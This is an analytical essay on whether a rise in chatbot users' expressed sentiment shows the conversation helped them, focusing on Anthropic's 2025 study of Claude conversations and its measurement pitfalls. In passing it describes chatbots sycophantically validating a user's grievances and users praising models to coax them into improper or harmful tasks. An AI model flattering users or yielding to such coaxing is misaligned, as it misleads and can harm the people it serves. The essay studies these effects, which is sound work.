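# Does a rise in users' expressed sentiment during a chatbot conversation show that the conversation did them good?

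## What is measured and what it is taken to show

Sentiment analysis scores written text for how positive or negative it sounds. A person can do the scoring, but at large scale a computer program does it. Companies that run chatbots can apply it to their conversation logs. One way is to score the user's messages at the start and end of a conversation, then subtract the starting score from the final one. The result is the sentiment change, which is above zero if the user sounded more positive at the end than at the start.

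Whether a rise in users' expressed sentiment shows that a conversation did them good depends on what exactly is measured, and on some assumptions that usually go unstated. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), published by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, treats such a rise as reassuring, with caveats. This reading is most natural for affective conversations, in which people turn to a chatbot for advice, coaching, counselling, company or emotional support, because someone who arrives upset and leaves sounding cheerful seems to have been helped.

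### A conversation scored by hand

In an invented example, a user who has quarrelled with her sister sends a chatbot six messages one evening. The first three are "My sister isn't speaking to me and I feel sick about it", "I said something awful at Dad's birthday and I can't take it back", and "I've been crying on and off since Sunday". The chatbot suggests a short letter of apology and drafts one. She replies "OK, a letter might be easier than calling", then "That draft is good, it sounds like me", and finally "Thank you so much, this really helped. Good night!"

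To turn this into numbers the scorer needs a scale. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of an AI coding assistant at Google, used five labels with a number for each: extremely negative (-1), negative (-0.5), neutral (0), positive (+0.5) and extremely positive (+1). On that scale a scorer who reads the woman's first three messages as one block would choose "negative", or -0.5. The last three, with the thank-you pulling the score up, come out as "positive", or +0.5. So:

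sentiment change = (+0.5) - (-0.5) = +1.0

The largest rise the scale allows is +2.0, from one end to the other, and she has covered half of it in an evening.

Small decisions about the method change this figure a good deal, even when the messages are the same and every calculation is correct. Suppose the scorer rates each of the six messages separately, giving -0.5 to each of the first three, then 0, +0.5 and +1.0 to the others. Subtracting the first half's average from the second half's again gives +1.0. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared only each participant's first and last messages, and by that rule the woman's change is +1.5. Nam and colleagues averaged over the conversation instead of calculating a change, and left out the opening message because a user's first message cannot be a reaction to anything the chatbot wrote. Her score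 is then +0.1, which is close to neutral.

How much of a conversation the method covers depends on its length. If the user wrote six messages, the first three and the last three cover all of them. If she wrote forty, the method skips the thirty-four in the middle, when she may have been upset or bored. If she wrote fewer than six, the two blocks overlap, and an analyst has to drop the conversation or shrink the blocks.

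### Why companies score logs

Conversation logs already exist in enormous quantities. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the tool Anthropic uses to analyse its own logs, observed that users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team of people could read carefully. A language model can read them cheaply. The paper puts the cost of one example run over 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

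Users' own opinions are much harder to come by. The coding assistant at Google has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside every reply. Over nine weeks, the 372 developers whom Nam and colleagues sampled pressed one of them on about 0.6% of turns, which amounts to some 2% of conversations. The authors put this down to people's unwillingness to interrupt their work. Sentiment scoring needs no such cooperation, and it produced a score for about 67% of the conversations, all except those in which the user wrote only once. (Most of these scores were neutral, since people who want a bug fixed seldom write with much feeling.)

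Research on emotional use shows the same imbalance. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to look for cues such as loneliness or dependence in more than 3 million conversations. Its pop-up survey of users received 4,076 responses. As the authors point out, these came from people who chose to answer, who may differ from those who did not.

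Privacy is another reason to use sentiment scores. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and would not expect an employee of the company to read along. Reading the conversations can also be hard on the employees, since, as Tamkin and colleagues noted, some of the material is distressing. Their tool therefore has a language model extract a few attributes from each conversation, group similar conversations and describe each group without personal details. It discards any group with too few users. The analyst receives a set of categories and counts. An average sentiment score fits that format well, but a diary or a long questionnaire does not, because it belongs to one identifiable person.

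These arrangements limit what researchers can learn. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and has let three outside groups use it to put their own questions to its logs. One group, at the University of Oxford, is studying how people feel while they use Claude. The researchers receive only categories and percentages. If a badly worded question leads the model to put conversations in the wrong category, the error is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cautions that the accuracy figures the company published for the tool in 2024 covered the topics of conversations, and that the 2024 paper included no such check of the tool's judgements about users' emotional state. Each of the three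 studies also drew its own random sample, so an analyst cannot use them to find out how a user who was upset last month is doing now.

The score can still be useful as a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what one wants to know. Nam and colleagues use it as a proxy for developers' satisfaction with a tool, and even there they recommend it as one signal among many. It is a weaker proxy for wellbeing, because the words of a user's next message relate much more closely to satisfaction with the last reply than to the user's wellbeing.

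### Sentiment, mood and wellbeing

Three things are easy to confuse here because an everyday sentence like "she was more positive afterwards" could refer to any of them.

Expressed sentiment is how positive or negative someone's written words sound, as scored by a human reader or a program. Someone who types "Well, that's the funeral booked" has written a neutral sentence, however they feel. When a program and a human reader give a text the same label, they agree on how the words sound, which doesn't establish how the writer feels.

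Momentary mood is how a person says they feel right now, usually on a short rating scale. For surveys in which people keep a diary of their day, *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recommends the question "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?", with answers from -3 to +3. People answer it as soon as they can after each activity. A researcher could ask the woman the same question before and after her chat. Her answers might be inaccurate, because people round up or give the answer that sounds brave, but they would be answers to a question about feeling, unlike the message "OK, a letter might be easier than calling".

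Wellbeing is how a person's life is going over weeks or longer. Researchers measure it with validated questionnaires, sets of questions whose reliability they have tested beforehand, on matters such as symptoms, loneliness, life satisfaction and day-to-day functioning. It has parts. OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) distinguishes affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia, or in plainer words feeling good, judging one's life to be good, and functioning well. The survey modules contain items for each:

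- Feeling good: "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits", with answers from "at no time" to "all of the time" over the past two weeks. The item comes from the WHO-5, a five-item index that the World Health Organization developed.
- Judging one's life good: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Functioning well: "Most days I get a sense of accomplishment from what I do", again from 0 to 10, for disagreement or agreement.

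A person can do well on one part of wellbeing and badly on another. The parent of a newborn may feel exhausted and low for weeks but still rate their life highly. A man who chats with a bot every evening may be in good spirits for most of two weeks but achieve nothing he cares about. If someone claims that a conversation improved a user's wellbeing, it is fair to ask which part improved.

Feeling good is part of both mood and wellbeing, which differ in how long the feeling lasts. According to the OECD guidelines, sadness is a normal part of life but becomes a warning sign for mental health when it persists. Questionnaires on mental health therefore ask about the past two or four weeks. If a respondent had a feeling on only one day of the past two weeks, interviewers are instructed to record it as not present at all. So if the woman's chat lifts her spirits only until bedtime, this kind of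 questionnaire is designed not to record the change.

A chatbot company can also measure wellbeing directly. Alongside their analysis of logs, Phang and colleagues ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT over 28 days, and gave them questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Such a study is slow and costly, and it covers hundreds of people, while a log analysis covers millions of conversations.

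### From a rise in sentiment to a benefit

Suppose now that the company wants to go from the woman's +1.0 to the conclusion that the conversation did her good. The inference needs a chain of three links:

- The words reflect the feeling. She sounded better at the end because she felt better.
- The conversation caused the change in feeling. Without it she would not have felt better by then, or not as much.
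- The change carries over into later wellbeing. Some weeks on, her life is going better than it would have gone otherwise.

If any step in the inference fails, the +1.0 is no longer a reason to think she benefited. She may still have benefited, since the letter may mend the quarrel even if she felt wretched while she wrote it.

Moderate confidence in each of the three links gives rather low confidence in the whole chain. If each link held in eight conversations out of ten, independently of the others, all three would hold in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of conversations. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, and in reality the links probably do affect one another.

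What users write can misrepresent how they feel. A user may type "this really helped" because that is a polite way to end the conversation, yet feel as bad as before. Her mood hasn't improved, so the conversation has produced no benefit that could last. Another user who writes only "ok will try that" may be hugely relieved and still score zero for sentiment. To check whether expressed sentiment matches mood, a researcher needs both the text and a mood rating from the same person at about the same time, but chat logs contain only the text.

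A user may sincerely feel better by the end of a conversation without the chatbot having caused the improvement, even a lasting one. Her sister might have sent a kind message halfway through, or she might have started the chat when she felt worst and would have calmed down that evening anyway. To tell whether the chatbot helped, one would need to know how she would have felt without the conversation, and no record of the conversation can show that, however long it is. A researcher can estimate the effect by comparing groups, ideally by assigning people at random to talk to the chatbot or do something else.

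The link between how she feels that evening and how she fares in the following weeks is the hardest to check, because someone has to go back and ask her. She may feel better because of the chatbot and still be no better off. Writing the letter might relieve the discomfort that would have made her call her sister, so that the letter stays in a drawer and by the summer the two have stopped speaking altogether. A fall in sentiment can also mislead. If the chatbot had asked her to look at the birthday from her sister's side, she might have logged off in a worse mood, with a lower score, and been back on speaking terms with her sister by the end of the month.

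## The 2025 analysis of Claude conversations

In June 2025 Anthropic published sentiment changes for real conversations, calculated in much the same way as the woman's +1.0. The company was concerned about downward spirals, in which a chatbot's replies keep deepening a user's low mood. It found that users in affective conversations typically sounded slightly more positive at the end than at the start, and took this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns.

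### From 4.5 million conversations to an average

The analysis started with a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations that people on Claude's Free and Pro plans held between 6 and 18 April 2025, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, sorted the conversations by answering fixed questions about each one. It excluded those whose main purpose was to produce content, such as a cover letter or a short story. The researchers added this step after a trial run on a public collection of chats, in which requests to write advertisements for coaching businesses were wrongly counted as affective conversations.

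The model also labelled each conversation with every category that applied: counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic or sexual roleplay, or none of these. This left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. To check the sorting, three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Their labels for conversation type matched the model's 84.3% of the time, so some conversations behind the result are probably in the wrong category, as the authors acknowledge.

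Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of all conversations. The researchers considered this too little to analyse and left roleplay out of the rest of the analysis. They also scored sentiment only in conversations with at least six messages from the user. This excludes people who wrote twice and gave up, some of whom may have left because the chatbot didn't help. The researchers do not say in the text how many conversations had at least six user messages.

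Haiku then rated the user's first three and last three messages on a five-label scale from "very negative" (-1) to "very positive" (+1), similar to the one used for the woman's messages. The researchers averaged the changes in rating for each type of conversation.

The analysis reports a 95% confidence interval around each average, calculated by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the original conversations, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. It indicates how far the result might have moved if chance had put different conversations into the sample. It does not show whether the labels are right, because every round reuses the same labels.

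### A slight rise, and most often no change

Users' expressed sentiment rose on average across the types of conversation. The paper shows the sizes of the increases in a bar chart and describes them as slight or modest.

A small average change can hide two large groups, one of people who cheer up a lot and one of people who end up feeling much worse. Anthropic checked for this by publishing the whole distribution, which has a single peak near zero and leans slightly positive. Large changes in either direction were uncommon, though in a sample this big even a rare outcome can affect many people.

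Some invented figures show how an average like this comes about. Suppose that 60 conversations out of 100 end on the same label as they began, 25 rise by one label and 15 fall by one. Then:

average change = (25 × 0.5 - 15 × 0.5) / 100 = +0.05

Most people in this group sounded the same throughout. The average rose by 0.05 because ten more people became more positive than became less positive, though no individual rose by that amount. People become slightly more positive on average as they talk to Claude, but this is easy to misread as a small increase for everyone.

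### What the classifier counts as positive

The prompt tells the model to consider only how the user expresses feeling and to ignore the subject. Joy, relief, peace and happiness count as positive, and sadness, crying, anger and frustration as negative. The prompt gives "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a dark topic with positive sentiment.

This rule is defensible for a measure of expressed sentiment. Without it, the model might mark every conversation about a divorce as negative, even if the user wrote cheerfully. But the rule makes the score a poor guide to how someone is doing. A person who has found peace in the thought of dying may be in more danger than one who is crying about it, so anyone worried about the user would want to know which thought brought the relief.

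The model must also call a text neutral if it contains no clear sign of feeling. Suppose the woman from the example had told the chatbot that she had been crying since Sunday, then spent the rest of the evening on practical questions, such as whether to post the letter or hand it over. Her score would have risen from -0.5 to 0 without a single happy word, and she might have felt exactly as bad as before.

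The scale cannot record that a user expressed no feeling, so such a user gets the same zero as one who writes that she feels neither good nor bad. In 2026, when Anthropic let outside researchers use a model to answer questions about conversations in its logs, it advised them to include an "n/a" option in any question the model had to answer for every conversation. It warned that a model will otherwise make a judgement even when the conversation offers little evidence for one.

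The appendix also doesn't make clear whether the model scored each set of three messages together or one message at a time, which affects the numbers. Suppose a user's last three messages are two plain questions followed by "I'm so relieved I could cry". If the model scored them one at a time, they might get 0, 0 and +1, which averages +0.33. If it scored them together, they would get a single label, which could be neutral (0), positive (+0.5) or very positive (+1).

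With one label per set, the measured change in a conversation can take only nine values, from -2 to +2 in steps of 0.5, so small shifts in tone go unrecorded. Averaging three labels per set makes the steps a third of that size. If the researchers used one label per set, the coarse scale may partly explain why "no change" was the most common result.

### Accuracy on single texts and accuracy on changes

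To test the classifier, the authors ran it on 1,000 texts from each of three standard collections already labelled for sentiment. It matched the existing label for 92.4% of IMDB film reviews and 84.1% of texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which also come from film reviews. On TweetEval, a collection of tweets, it matched 67.6%, against 73.4% for the best system the authors cite.

The two higher figures are less relevant than they look because they come from collections with only two labels, positive and negative. The authors counted the classifier's "neutral" as positive, so confusing neutral with positive did not lower its score. Large swings are uncommon in the Claude conversations, so detecting a change depends almost entirely on telling negative from neutral and neutral from positive. Only TweetEval tests both distinctions, and the classifier got about one in three of its texts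 wrong, judged by the collection's labels. None of the three collections tests whether the classifier can tell "positive" from "very positive".

Some of the disagreements are not really errors, because the labels on film reviews record whether the writer liked the film, while the prompt asks about emotional tone. A very sad review can still recommend the film. The researchers reviewed the mismatches and attributed most of them to this difference. That is a fair defence of the classifier, but it also makes the benchmarks a weak test of how well it judges emotional tone, which is what the study needed. People also labelled 100 real conversations, but they checked only the type of conversation, whether it was content creation and whether Claude pushed back. The paper reports no rate of agreement between the classifier and human labellers for sentiment on real conversations.

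A program that scores single texts well can still get changes wrong, because a change depends on two labels and either can be mistaken. If the classifier were right 67.6% of the time at both the start and the end of a conversation, and its errors at the two points were unrelated, both labels would be right in about 46% of conversations (0.676 × 0.676).

This is only a limited problem for the study, because errors can cancel out. If a program scores everyone's sentiment half a point too low, subtracting the score at the start of a conversation from the score at the end removes the error. Random errors largely disappear in an average over many thousands of conversations.

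Classifier errors distort the measured change only when they differ between the start and end of a conversation. Suppose nobody's tone changes, but in one conversation out of ten the classifier misclassifies a polite last message as happy and scores it 0.5 too high. The average measured change is then +0.05. Adding more conversations would narrow the confidence interval around that figure without bringing it closer to zero.

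Anthropic concluded that the classifier is safe to use for tracking emotional shifts within a conversation. That requires its errors to be about the same at the start of a conversation as at the end. The benchmarks cannot show this because they consist of separate texts, with no pairs written by the same person at the start and end of a conversation. Researchers could test it directly by having people label the start and end of a few hundred real chats, without knowing which was which, and comparing the changes in their labels with the changes the classifier found.

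Such a test would still only show how the messages sound. The researchers never asked users how they felt. They could have done so, as Phang and colleagues had in their ChatGPT trial earlier in 2025, which compared the contents of 31,857 conversations with participants' own reports of outcomes such as loneliness and dependence.

### The conclusion and the authors' caveats

Anthropic stated its conclusion with varying strength. In its list of key findings, it wrote that the rise in sentiment suggests that Claude "doesn't reinforce or amplify negative patterns". Further down, it wrote that Claude "generally avoids" reinforcing them and called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring".

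The same post acknowledges most of the objections a critic would raise. It says that the analysis covered only the language people used in single conversations, and that it cannot establish lasting benefits or what caused any real-world emotional outcome. The analysis did not follow users over time or study emotional dependency. It also left out extreme patterns of use and the reinforcement of delusions, which are among the first places to look for a spiral.

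According to a footnote, the rise may partly reflect people presenting their problem in the first few messages, which makes them sound negative, and discussing it in more neutral language later. This deserves more prominence than a footnote because it changes what the result should be compared with. If so, and because unemotional text counts as neutral, many conversations would show a rise even if the chatbot were useless. Thanks and farewells probably also raise the score, as does regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked at a low point to score closer to average later.

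The right baseline is therefore the change in sentiment expected in the ordinary course of a conversation, not zero. If that change were a rise of 0.1, to use invented figures, an observed rise of 0.05 would mean that users ended up sounding worse than expected. Nobody knows the real baseline. Scoring conversations in which people describe a problem to someone who gives no help would give some idea of it, but the paper includes no such comparison.

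A user's tone can also improve while a negative pattern gets stronger. Suppose the chatbot had told the woman that her sister was oversensitive and owed her the apology. She might have cheered up at once, but her habit of blaming her sister, which caused the quarrel, would have grown stronger. According to the analysis, Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of these conversations, and a conversation without much pushback may entrench whatever view the user arrived with.

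The study also could not have detected a decline over weeks. The sample contains at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, so nearly everyone appears once. If a man came back every night a little more desperate but calmed down a little during each conversation, the study would record a rise in sentiment on whichever night it sampled.

### What the study does establish

These objections count heavily against the claim that the conversations did people good, but the analysis did not quite make that claim. It looked for a particular harm, in which talking to Claude makes people more and more miserable within a conversation, and its measure could have detected that. If a large share of users had started out worried and ended in open despair, the average would probably have fallen, or the distribution would have shown a second peak on the negative side, but neither happened.

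The paper also makes the study easy to criticise. It includes the exact prompt and the accuracy figures, even the unflattering one for tweets, and reports a test of whether the average masked a group of people who got worse. It is fair to conclude that in April 2025 long affective conversations with Claude did not usually end with users sounding much worse than when they began. That is worth knowing about a product that millions of people use without supervision. But the finding describes Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced, and a chatbot that the company did not build mainly for emotional support.

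Some press coverage was less cautious than the analysis. Ticong's article for eWEEK, *Emotional AI?* (2025), was subtitled "Claude Makes Users Feel Better as They Chat" and reported that users often leave feeling emotionally lighter, though nobody had measured how users felt when they left. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* was more careful and included the researchers' caveats that the results were preliminary and that expressed sentiment is a limited measure. The physician and researcher Eric Topol told Axios that large, rigorous, longer trials are needed, because relieving someone's anxiety for a very short time is not the goal.

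### What later studies measured

Studies have continued to report scores for changes in sentiment, though the clearest cases come from outside the chatbot companies' analyses of their own logs. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a small trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills, reported such a score but cautioned that it does not establish a change in emotional state.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) measured sentiment more finely in customer service chats at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. It used a language model to label the customer's sentiment in every round, which let the researchers trace it through the whole chat. The model also rated the first message in each of 27,469 chats, so the researchers could match chats partly by the customer's starting state. The same method would show how sentiment changes in the middle of affective conversations, and it would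 allow a fairer comparison between users who arrive equally upset. It would still measure only what users write, and a lonely user's idea of success is much less clear than that of a customer who wants a refund.

Developers have also looked at things other than users' average tone. Anthropic grades Claude's replies in tests involving conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its 2026 log studies cover sycophancy in personal guidance and conversations in which AI disempowers users by undermining their own judgement. OpenAI has counted rare warning signs. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, the company estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Groups this small would barely move an average, so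 counting them separately is a better way to look for serious harm.

The Oxford group that studies how people feel while using Claude has early results from roughly 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic, the group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Warmth may make people more positive, but friendly users may equally draw warmer replies, and correlation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

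Some developers, such as Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, now ask users about their symptoms and daily functioning over several weeks. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, reported large average falls in depression and anxiety among 299 adults after ten weeks, although 57.2% were in a group that did not respond. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the chatbot. Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, looked at changes in functioning over the first four weeks of use.

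For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 about their life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and sense of their own capabilities, and surveyed 624 of them again in September. How long people spent with Claude and how many conversations they had were almost unrelated to their wellbeing, according to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). Among those who answered twice, life satisfaction did not change significantly, while the average score for capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5.

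This comes much closer to answering whether Claude is good for people, because it covers their lives over six months, but it cannot settle the question either. Diario TI's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language news report, lists the limits that the authors acknowledge: there was no comparison group of people who do not use Claude, the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and only 28% of participants completed the second survey. Those who had cut down their use of Claude were more likely to drop out, so the follow-up may be missing people whose experience discouraged them from using Claude.

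## How sentiment can rise when nobody is better off

The rise Anthropic found was slight, so anything that adds a few hundredths of a point to the average could account for it. Several ordinary features of conversations can do that without the chatbot helping anybody, such as how people say goodbye, the order in which they bring things up, the state they are in when they start typing, and when they give up.

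### Thanks and goodbyes

The woman who quarrelled with her sister ended her chat with "Thank you so much, this really helped. Good night!" Without that message, her last block consists of "OK, a letter might be easier than calling" and "That draft is good, it sounds like me". A scorer who reads these two together would probably call them neutral, so her sentiment change falls from +1.0 to +0.5. Half of her improvement was in the goodbye. (If the scorer rates each message separately, the two remaining messages average +0.25 and the change is +0.75, so the goodbye accounts for a quarter.)

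People end conversations this way whether or not they feel better. In *Opening up Closings*, the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks (1973) studied recordings of everyday talk and argued that speakers bring a conversation to a close together, usually with a pair of matching remarks such as "goodbye" and "goodbye". "OK", "see you" and "thank you" can serve the same purpose. A speaker who just falls silent comes across as angry or brusque.

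Speakers also prepare to end a conversation, and one may do this by closing the topic with conventional wisdom that the other can easily agree with. In a transcript from Schegloff and Sacks, a woman remarks that things always work out for the best, her friend says "Oh certainly", and they say goodnight a few words later. A sentiment classifier might well score that exchange as positive, though it tells us little about how either woman felt.

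Politeness also leads people to use cheerful words. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) traces politeness to concern for the other person and a wish to be liked, and notes that people often carry their polite habits over to language models. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) lists common strategies that include gratitude, optimistic words and exaggerated approval, such as "Your idea is absolutely fantastic!" A program that detects joy will find it in such a sentence, whatever the writer feels. *Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts for Conversational Analysis in Daily Dialog Data* (2021) analysed politeness in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues in which the line "Thank you, thank you, thanks again" has the emotion label "happiness".

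Some people say goodbye to chatbots, even though closing the window without a word would offend nobody. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 common ways of saying goodbye, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 11.8% of those from an earlier study of loneliness. The more messages people wrote, the more likely they were to say goodbye, and in very long conversations the share passed 50%. Anthropic's minimum of six user messages therefore selects for conversations that are more likely to include a goodbye.

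Thanks follow a similar pattern. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) analysed about 295,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a free chatbot website. Users typically thanked the chatbot in their last message, and thanks became more frequent up to the user's fourth turn.

Users rarely express satisfaction in logs of everyday tasks, though. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 to look for messages that did so in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn, 5,447 (3.7%) contained a message expressing satisfaction, a category that includes thanks, praise and friendly closings. Dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 (9.1%).

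To see what this could do to an average, suppose that thanks alone lift a share p of closing blocks by one label, from neutral to positive. One label is worth 0.5, so:

rise in the average = 0.5 × p

If every satisfied conversation in WildChat got such a lift, the average would rise by about 0.02. If every goodbye to Flourish produced the same lift, the average would rise by about 0.06, and if half of all conversations ended this way, it would rise by 0.25. These are upper limits, since a bare "gtg" would leave the label at neutral. Thanks are probably more common after a long talk about a divorce than after a bug fix, but none of these studies counted them in the last three messages of affective conversations, which would be needed to estimate the effect there.

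The way conversations end could also lower the score. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS by hand, and found that users' later messages often contained negative feedback and seldom positive. Much of this negative feedback would score as neutral, because they count rephrasing a request or asking for more detail as negative. But a user whose last three messages are complaints about a wrong answer will still lower the average.

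*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) reports that thank-you messages to ChatGPT often come at the end of a successful exchange, so a user who got nothing out of a conversation is presumably less likely to send one. But the exchange may have succeeded only in giving the user what they asked for. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, apparently because users tend to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. Some of the praise was part of an attempt to coax the model into a harmful task. An angry user who gets help with a vicious message to an ex-husband may be just as grateful as the woman was for help with her letter of apology.

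### Trouble first, plans later

Without the goodbye, the woman's score still rises by 0.5. She began with "I feel sick about it" and "I've been crying on and off since Sunday", and by the end she was discussing a letter. Anthropic acknowledged in its footnote that describing trouble sounds negative while making a plan sounds neutral.

There is a good reason for conversations to run in this order. Schegloff and Sacks observed that the first topic has a special status, because the other person can take it as the reason for the conversation. Someone who comes to a chatbot with a problem will therefore usually start with it. Schegloff and Sacks also linked making arrangements with a conversation nearing its end.

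If a share q of conversations moves from negative to neutral only because the user has finished describing the problem, the average rises by 0.5 × q, as it does with thanks. If q is 10%, the rise is 0.05. If thanks also raise sentiment by one label in 10% of conversations, whether the same ones or others, the total rise is 0.10.

Some people calm down once they have a plan, and their change in tone reflects relief. But someone who feels as bad as before gets the same +0.5 if their tone changes in the same way.

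However, people don't always start with what matters most. Schegloff and Sacks noted that speakers often hold something back until it fits what someone else has just said. In one of their transcripts, a man mentions 56 minutes into a conversation that he was in a bad car accident the night before. A chatbot user might spend half an hour organising her week before writing that she has been having panic attacks at work. Her sentiment score would drop sharply, even if telling someone helped her.

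An analyst could reduce this problem by labelling what the user is doing in each message, such as describing a problem, answering a question or planning, and comparing only messages with the same label. If a woman describes the quarrel again at the end of the evening and sounds less upset than she did at the start, that is better evidence that her feelings have changed than a calmer message about the price of stamps would be.

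### Starting at a low point

A user's opening score depends partly on how they usually sound and partly on temporary influences, such as a bad afternoon, an unusually blunt sentence or a mistake by the classifier. Among the conversations with the lowest opening scores, many will be ones in which these influences happened to lower the score. Some of the influences will be gone by the end of the conversation, so the average score rises even if nothing has helped these users, an effect called regression to the mean.

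Its size is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let m be the average score, and suppose that both the average and the spread of scores are the same at the end as at the start. Let r be the correlation between users' opening and closing scores, which is 1 if the closing score follows exactly from the opening one and 0 if the opening score is no help in predicting it. For someone who opened at s, the best straight-line prediction of the closing score is m + r(s - m). Subtracting the opening score gives:

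expected change = (1 - r) × (m - s)

If opening and closing sentiment scores both average 0 and have a correlation of 0.4, a user who opens on "negative" (-0.5) can be expected to close 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 higher without any help from the chatbot. That is more than half the step between labels. The 0.4 is an invented figure, and a higher correlation would make the effect smaller. At 0.8, the expected rise is only 0.1.

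The formula also predicts that users who opened at +0.5 will lose 0.3. Over a complete sample, the gains and losses cancel because deviations from the average sum to zero. Regression to the mean can therefore raise the average only if the sample over-represents users who opened low.

Sentiment can rise without anyone being better off if an analyst studies only users who arrived upset. Anthropic instead used a classifier to label conversations as affective based on the whole transcript, so distress near the end could bring a conversation into the sample as easily as distress near the start. This selection method doesn't particularly favour a rise.

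The users may cause it themselves, because people tend to seek help when they feel worse than usual. The woman opened the chat on one of her worst evenings of the year, so the conversation began well below m, which in her case is her own usual level. Low points tend to pass as tempers cool and panic subsides. Trials of medical treatments face the same difficulty, because patients often enrol when their symptoms are at their worst and many would have improved without the treatment.

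Recovery of this kind differs from the evening-out of classifier errors because the user really does feel better, though the chatbot isn't the cause. Recovery also takes time, while blunt sentences and classifier errors need none to even out. If the woman writes her six messages in ten minutes, she has little time to recover, but if she takes all evening she may recover a good deal. Suppose her tone would have climbed a fifth of the way back to normal by bedtime without the chatbot. Then her score would have gone from -0.5 to -0.4, and 0.1 of her rise comes from the passing of time.

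### Conversations that never reach the average

Anthropic's six-message threshold can also produce a rise, if unhappy users are more likely to leave before they reach it.

Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot that makes no difference on average. If they all stayed, 30 would end one label higher, 40 would end where they began and 30 would end one label lower, for an average change of zero. Now suppose that 15 of the 30 who are getting more upset give up before their sixth message. The analyst sees the other 85 conversations:

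average change = (30 × 0.5 - 15 × 0.5) / 85 = +0.09

The chatbot has not helped anyone more than before. The analyst has simply lost sight of half the people it failed.

Similarly, in real logs, Schneider and colleagues found that users' later messages were often less toxic than their first ones. One reason was that the chatbots refused many toxic requests, and the users who made those requests stopped after one turn. The drop in average toxicity therefore doesn't by itself show that talking to a chatbot makes people more civil.

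Users also leave over longer periods. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, studied 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates donated from more than a year of use. Frustration and repeated rewording of prompts predicted that a student would stop using ChatGPT. Users who give up on a chatbot in March are missing from any sample of its April conversations.

Satisfied users also leave early. Someone who gets what she needs from the second reply and writes "perfect, thanks" falls short of six messages, so her success isn't counted. If 15 of the 30 improving users left this way, the average for the remaining 70 would return to zero. So the threshold can bias the result in either direction. A company could show which by publishing how many affective conversations fell below the threshold and the sentiment of the last message in each. It would be a bad sign if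 many of these short conversations ended in "forget it".

### A small group that gets much worse

Even with every conversation included and every score correct, a rise in the average is compatible with serious harm to a few people. Suppose that 1% of conversations fall by 1.0, or two whole labels, and that the other 99% rise by 0.06 on average:

average change = 0.99 × 0.06 - 0.01 × 1.0 = +0.05

The average would be the same if every group of users had sounded slightly better by the end. But in 100,000 conversations, 1,000 would have ended with the user sounding far worse than at the start. Publishing the whole distribution, as Anthropic did, will reveal a large group of such users, but a group of 1% would be hard to see on the chart.

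Counting the large falls separately, as OpenAI did with rare warning signs, is difficult because classifier errors that cancel out in an average still distort a count of rare events. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a real fall of two labels, and the classifier catches them all but also wrongly reports such a fall in another 2%. Two out of three flagged conversations are then false alarms. Some of the real falls will also be harmless, as when a user mentions her main worry only at the end. Someone has to read the flagged conversations to tell these cases apart, but companies restrict such reading to protect users' privacy.

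### Whether the distortions cancel in a comparison

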